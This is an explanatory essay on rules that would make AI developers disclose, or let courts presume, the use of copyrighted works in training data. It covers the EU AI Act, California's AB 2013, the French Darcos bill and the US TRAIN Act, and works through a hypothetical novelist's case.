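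Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a novel matters most after training. If they do, a company that offers the weights for download may be distributing the novel, even if a court has found the training itself to be fair use. Whether the developer used the novel is a separate question, and for most books it has a different answer. A developer makes copies when it collects and processes training data, and Lemley and Cooper note that defendants in the training cases concede those copies and defend them as fair use. A novelist can still sue over those copies if the model can't reproduce her book, but she needs the developer's files or its admission to prove that they existed.

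## Should developers have to disclose or disprove the use of a work?

An author usually has to sue before she can see a developer's files. To help authors, some laws make developers publish information about their training data. Lawmakers have also proposed letting an author with little evidence demand an answer from the developer. If the answer wasn't good enough, the court would assume that the developer had used her work. Depending on the proposal, she would need an outside test only to show that the use was plausible, or wouldn't need one at all.

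| Rule | What the author needs first | What she gets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing | A public summary of the training data | In force |
| California's AB 2013 | Nothing | A public summary of the datasets | Took effect on January 1, 2026 |
| French bill | One sign that makes the use plausible | A presumption of use, which the developer can rebut | Passed the Senate, awaiting a vote in the National Assembly |
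| European Parliament resolution | A developer that hasn't disclosed everything required | A presumption of use, which the developer can rebut | Non-binding |
| US TRAIN Act | A sworn statement that she believes the developer used her work | Records of her works in the training data, or a presumption of copying if the developer doesn't comply | Bill |

### What the public summaries contain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains what the summary should contain. Developers list all large public datasets and describe their other data. For material copied from the web, they name their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), say when they collected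 the material, and list the top 10 percent of websites they copied. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The French deputy Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, quotes the template's rule that developers rank websites by how much content they took from each. If each copied 2 million sites, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one only 1,000. A novelist's 40-page site would probably be on neither list. If her stories are on a big blogging platform, the list may include the platform, but it won't show whether the developer copied her pages.

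She has a better chance if the summary names a dataset whose contents are known, such as Books3, because she can then find out whether her novel is in it. But a developer that bought a private collection of e-books only has to describe it. Under the AI Act, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should protect trade secrets. Maurel objects that a summary by definition can't list every protected work.

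The Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, about the use of their works from particular websites. That would come much closer to answering the novelist's question, but it is voluntary.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of items, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material. A developer can say that a dataset includes copyrighted material without naming any work. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

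Most authors therefore can't find a particular work in either kind of summary. But a summary that names a website or a pirated collection could help an author under a rule that accepts weaker evidence.

### The French presumption

French senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced a bill in December 2025 that would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. Under the version in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a civil court would presume that a company used a protected work if a single indication from the AI system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that it didn't use the work. The rule would also apply to lawsuits already under way.

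The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, and a National Assembly committee left it unchanged in June. According to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026), the committee approved a compromise amendment on November 18. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported that the full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time.

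The bill doesn't define "plausible" or list what counts as an indication. The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion from France's highest administrative court, gives examples that include the system's answers, technical expert reports, scientific articles, public statements by developers, and facts revealed in foreign lawsuits. A membership test could therefore qualify if an expert presented it. So could OpenAI's confirmation in the New York litigation that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from LibGen. A French novelist whose book is in that library might not have to test those models.

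Maurel would accept much weaker signs. He suggests that an output in an artist's style could trigger the presumption, and mentions the many AI images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Few people would doubt that the developer used pictures from such a famous studio. But an output that resembles a crime novelist's style is very weak evidence that the developer used that novelist's books, because a model can learn a similar style from hundreds of other crime novels.

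The presumption covers only whether a company used a work, not whether that use infringed copyright. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder hasn't opted out in an appropriate way, and developers rely on this exception for training. A judge who presumed that a company had used a novel would still have to decide whether the exception applied. The EU's Court of Justice is considering a case on this question, and Maurel expects a ruling in early 2027.

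### Rules that don't need a test

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that goes further than the French bill. The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. The EU's intellectual property office could then notify the rights holders. If a developer didn't fully meet these transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used any relevant work. A developer that lost a case would also pay the author's reasonable legal costs.

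Under this proposal, an author would only have to prove that the developer's disclosure was incomplete, without any evidence from the model. That could be easy, since one missing item would make a list of billions incomplete. The resolution isn't binding, and the Commission has not promised to propose a presumption. It replied that it would explore whether rights holders need other ways to get information and look into measures to strengthen their position when they enforce their rights.

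The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let an author ask the clerk of a US federal court for a subpoena by swearing that she believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on her work. The developer would have to hand over copies of her works from the training data, or records that identify them with certainty. If it didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. Courts could penalize requests made in bad faith, and the author would have to keep what she received confidential. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

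This threshold is lower than the French bill's, since the author's belief is enough. But the consequences for an honest developer are also milder. If it has searchable records and her book isn't in them, it can say so, and the matter may end there. Under the French bill, the author would first have to sue.

### One novel with and without a presumption

Suppose a French novelist, Claire Vasseur, thinks that a company called Norvane trained its chatbot on her book. The book is too obscure for the chatbot to recite, but a text-only membership test flags it. If, as in the earlier example of 10,000 works, Norvane used one work in ten, and the test flags 42 percent of used works and 5 percent of unused ones, the chance that Norvane used her novel is 48 percent.

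| Norvane's training data | Result without the presumption | Result with the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, and contains the novel | Vasseur can prove use only if she gets access to the data | The court finds that Norvane used the novel |
| Complete, and doesn't contain the novel | Vasseur loses | Norvane searches the data, rebuts the presumption and wins |
| Deleted | Vasseur loses | The court finds that Norvane used the novel, whether or not it did |

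The right-hand column applies only if the judge accepts that the test makes the use plausible. Norvane would object that nobody outside the company knows the test's false positive rate. The presumption doesn't remove this problem, so Vasseur would still need a good comparison with similar novels that Norvane is known not to have used. But she would no longer have to get from 48 percent to more than 50, or find a test with an error rate low enough for proof.

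Even if the court finds that Norvane used the novel, Vasseur may lose the case. If Norvane copied it from a website where she had lawfully published it without opting out, the text and data mining exception might apply. If the copy came from a pirate library, Norvane would have difficulty showing that it had lawful access.

The presumption matters most when the data is gone. In the earlier example, the test flagged 420 used and 450 unused works. If all 870 authors sued a developer that had deleted its data, a court applying the presumption would wrongly find use in 450 cases, while a court without it would wrongly reject 420 claims. At these rates, the two rules produce about the same number of mistakes, so the choice between them decides whether those mistakes harm developers or authors. If the test's false positive rate were 20 percent, the presumption would produce 1,800 wrong findings,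 and the case for it would be much weaker.

### What rights holders argue

The main argument for a presumption is that only the developer has the evidence. The Conseil d'Etat accepts that authors have trouble proving use because training data is not public and may be a trade secret, and it sees the bill as a way to reduce this imbalance. An author who has opted out of text and data mining can't tell whether developers respected her choice, so she can't enforce the opt-out or negotiate a licence.

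The present rules can also reward a developer for keeping poor records. When authors must prove use, a developer that deletes its training data makes their claims harder to win, although a court may penalize it for destroying evidence during a lawsuit. If the law presumed use, good records would help a developer show that it hadn't used a work. Maurel expects that developers would then document their sources better and buy licences before anyone sues.

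He also doubts that courts would face a flood of claims, because lawsuits are expensive and most authors have far less money than AI companies. This argument is more convincing for individual novelists than for large publishers or firms that could buy up claims.

### What developers argue

Mistral, the French AI developer, and the electronics industry association Afnum oppose the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues that the bill's low threshold would encourage "copyright trolling", in which people sue mainly to extract settlements. He also says that a developer can't prove that it didn't use one work among billions of parameters.

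A developer would check whether it had used a work by searching its training data, not the model's parameters. AI2's public tool can search 4.6 trillion tokens in seconds. However, it is difficult to show that a work was not used if the developer has lost part of its data, reworded the texts or bought them from a supplier with poor records.

But a civil court doesn't need certainty. Suppose Norvane still has 80 percent of its training data and a reliable search doesn't find Vasseur's novel. If the novel was equally likely to be in any part of the data, the chance that Norvane used it falls from 48 to about 16 percent. A judge could then reasonably treat the presumption as rebutted. The Conseil d'Etat expects judges to weigh all the evidence from both sides and order an expert examination when necessary.

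Rudoni asks why France needs a presumption if courts can already order such an examination at the author's request. An examination may be enough when the developer has complete records, but it doesn't settle who should lose when records are missing, which is when the presumption makes the most difference.

The risk of false accusations is harder to address. Because one indication is enough, an author could run many tests and present only the one that flagged her book. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring authors to disclose every test they ran.

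In *Amendement N° AC15*, the deputy Thevenot (2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead of one. If Vasseur needed positive results from two independent tests, each with the 42 and 5 percent rates in her case, both tests would flag about 176 of the 1,000 used works and only 23 of the 9,000 unused ones. Most authors with valid claims would then fail to trigger the presumption. The second test would also add little accuracy if it made the same errors as the first, such as mistaking older writing for training data.

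Another deputy, Bothorel (2026), proposed in *Amendement N° AC9* to drop the presumption for developers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but the Assembly's committee rejected this. Like the European Parliament's proposal, the amendment would have rewarded openness, but it would have accepted much less detailed disclosure. A developer could have avoided the presumption by publishing a summary in which Vasseur could not have found her novel.

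Developers also fear that defending themselves would expose trade secrets, such as which sources they chose and how they filtered them. The European Parliament argues that merely identifying other people's works reveals no trade secret. This argument is easier to accept for one title than for a complete list. To answer Vasseur, Norvane would only have to let an independent expert search for her novel. The Conseil d'Etat expects such examinations to protect trade secrets. Midy (2026) proposed in *Amendement N° 99* that a government decree set rules for using a trusted third party.

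*Amendement N° 36* (Thevenot and Genetet, 2026) would instead bar courts from using the presumption to force a developer to disclose trade secrets. This leaves open what happens if a developer says its only rebuttal evidence is a trade secret. If courts drop the presumption in such cases, developers can avoid it by claiming secrecy, but if courts keep it, the amendment offers developers little protection.

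Industry groups warned that some models could become unavailable in France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they named no example. Withdrawing from France might not exempt a developer, because the Conseil d'Etat considers that the rule would cover damage in France from a model sold there or from outputs used there, wherever the model was trained.

In Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026), industry representatives say that stricter EU rules could place a crippling burden on European companies. Large developers can spread the cost of an index and a legal team over many customers, while a start-up may have to pay for both before it has much revenue. If an examination costs more than a settlement, a start-up may pay for a work it never used.

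The burden could be worst for a company that builds an application on someone else's model. The French bill covers providers of both models and systems, so Vasseur could sue a small firm that had no part in the training and has never seen the data. The Conseil d'Etat points out that the firm could bring the model's developer into the case and might then escape liability entirely. But if the developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate, the firm would have to rebut the presumption without the records it needs.
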